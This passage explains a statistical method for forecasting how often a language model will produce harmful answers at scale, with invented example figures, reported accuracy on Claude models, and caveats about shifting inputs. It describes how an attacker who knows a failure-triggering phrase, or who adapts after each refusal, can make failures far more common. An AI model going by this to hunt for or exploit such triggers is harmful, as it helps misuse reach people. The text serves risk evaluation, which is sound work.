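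1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share 1/*n* of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back to a probability.

Two invented measurements are enough to show the pattern:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
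|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1.7% | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. Small measurement errors can change the forecasts a great deal. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as large, the last forecast would have been 0.3%.

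The researchers tested the method on older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the single riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

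An estimate that is off by a factor of ten may be accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but it is too rough to show that a risk is acceptably small. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which is quick to calculate, but a model could produce equally dangerous instructions in other words.

Small probabilities can also add up over many queries, even if no single query is very risky. A thousand queries, each with an elicitation probability of 0.1%, have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

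### When the inputs change

Like the bound from a clean test record, these estimates hold only while the input distribution stays the same. Suppose a model fails only on one unusual phrase, which appears in 1 in 100 million queries. If someone publishes the phrase and it then appears in 1 in 1,000 queries, failures become 100,000 times more common.

A developer can allow for a limited change in the input distribution. If no input becomes more than *k* times as likely as before, the probability of failure rises by at most a factor of *k*. If an estimate of 1 in 100 million is right and *k* = 10, the new probability is at most 1 in 10 million. But an attacker who knows the phrase that triggers the failure can send it every time, and *k* would then have to be too large to give a useful limit.

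Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a trial release could make the two sets more alike, but it would not help with changes after the trial. In their misuse tests, they also assume that attackers do not adapt, but real attackers can learn from each refusal and change their next query.

A proof does not have this weakness within the region it covers. The head-on property of the ACAS Xu networks holds no matter how often head-on encounters occur, even if someone deliberately flies at the aircraft. But the property does not cover aircraft closer than 1,500 feet.
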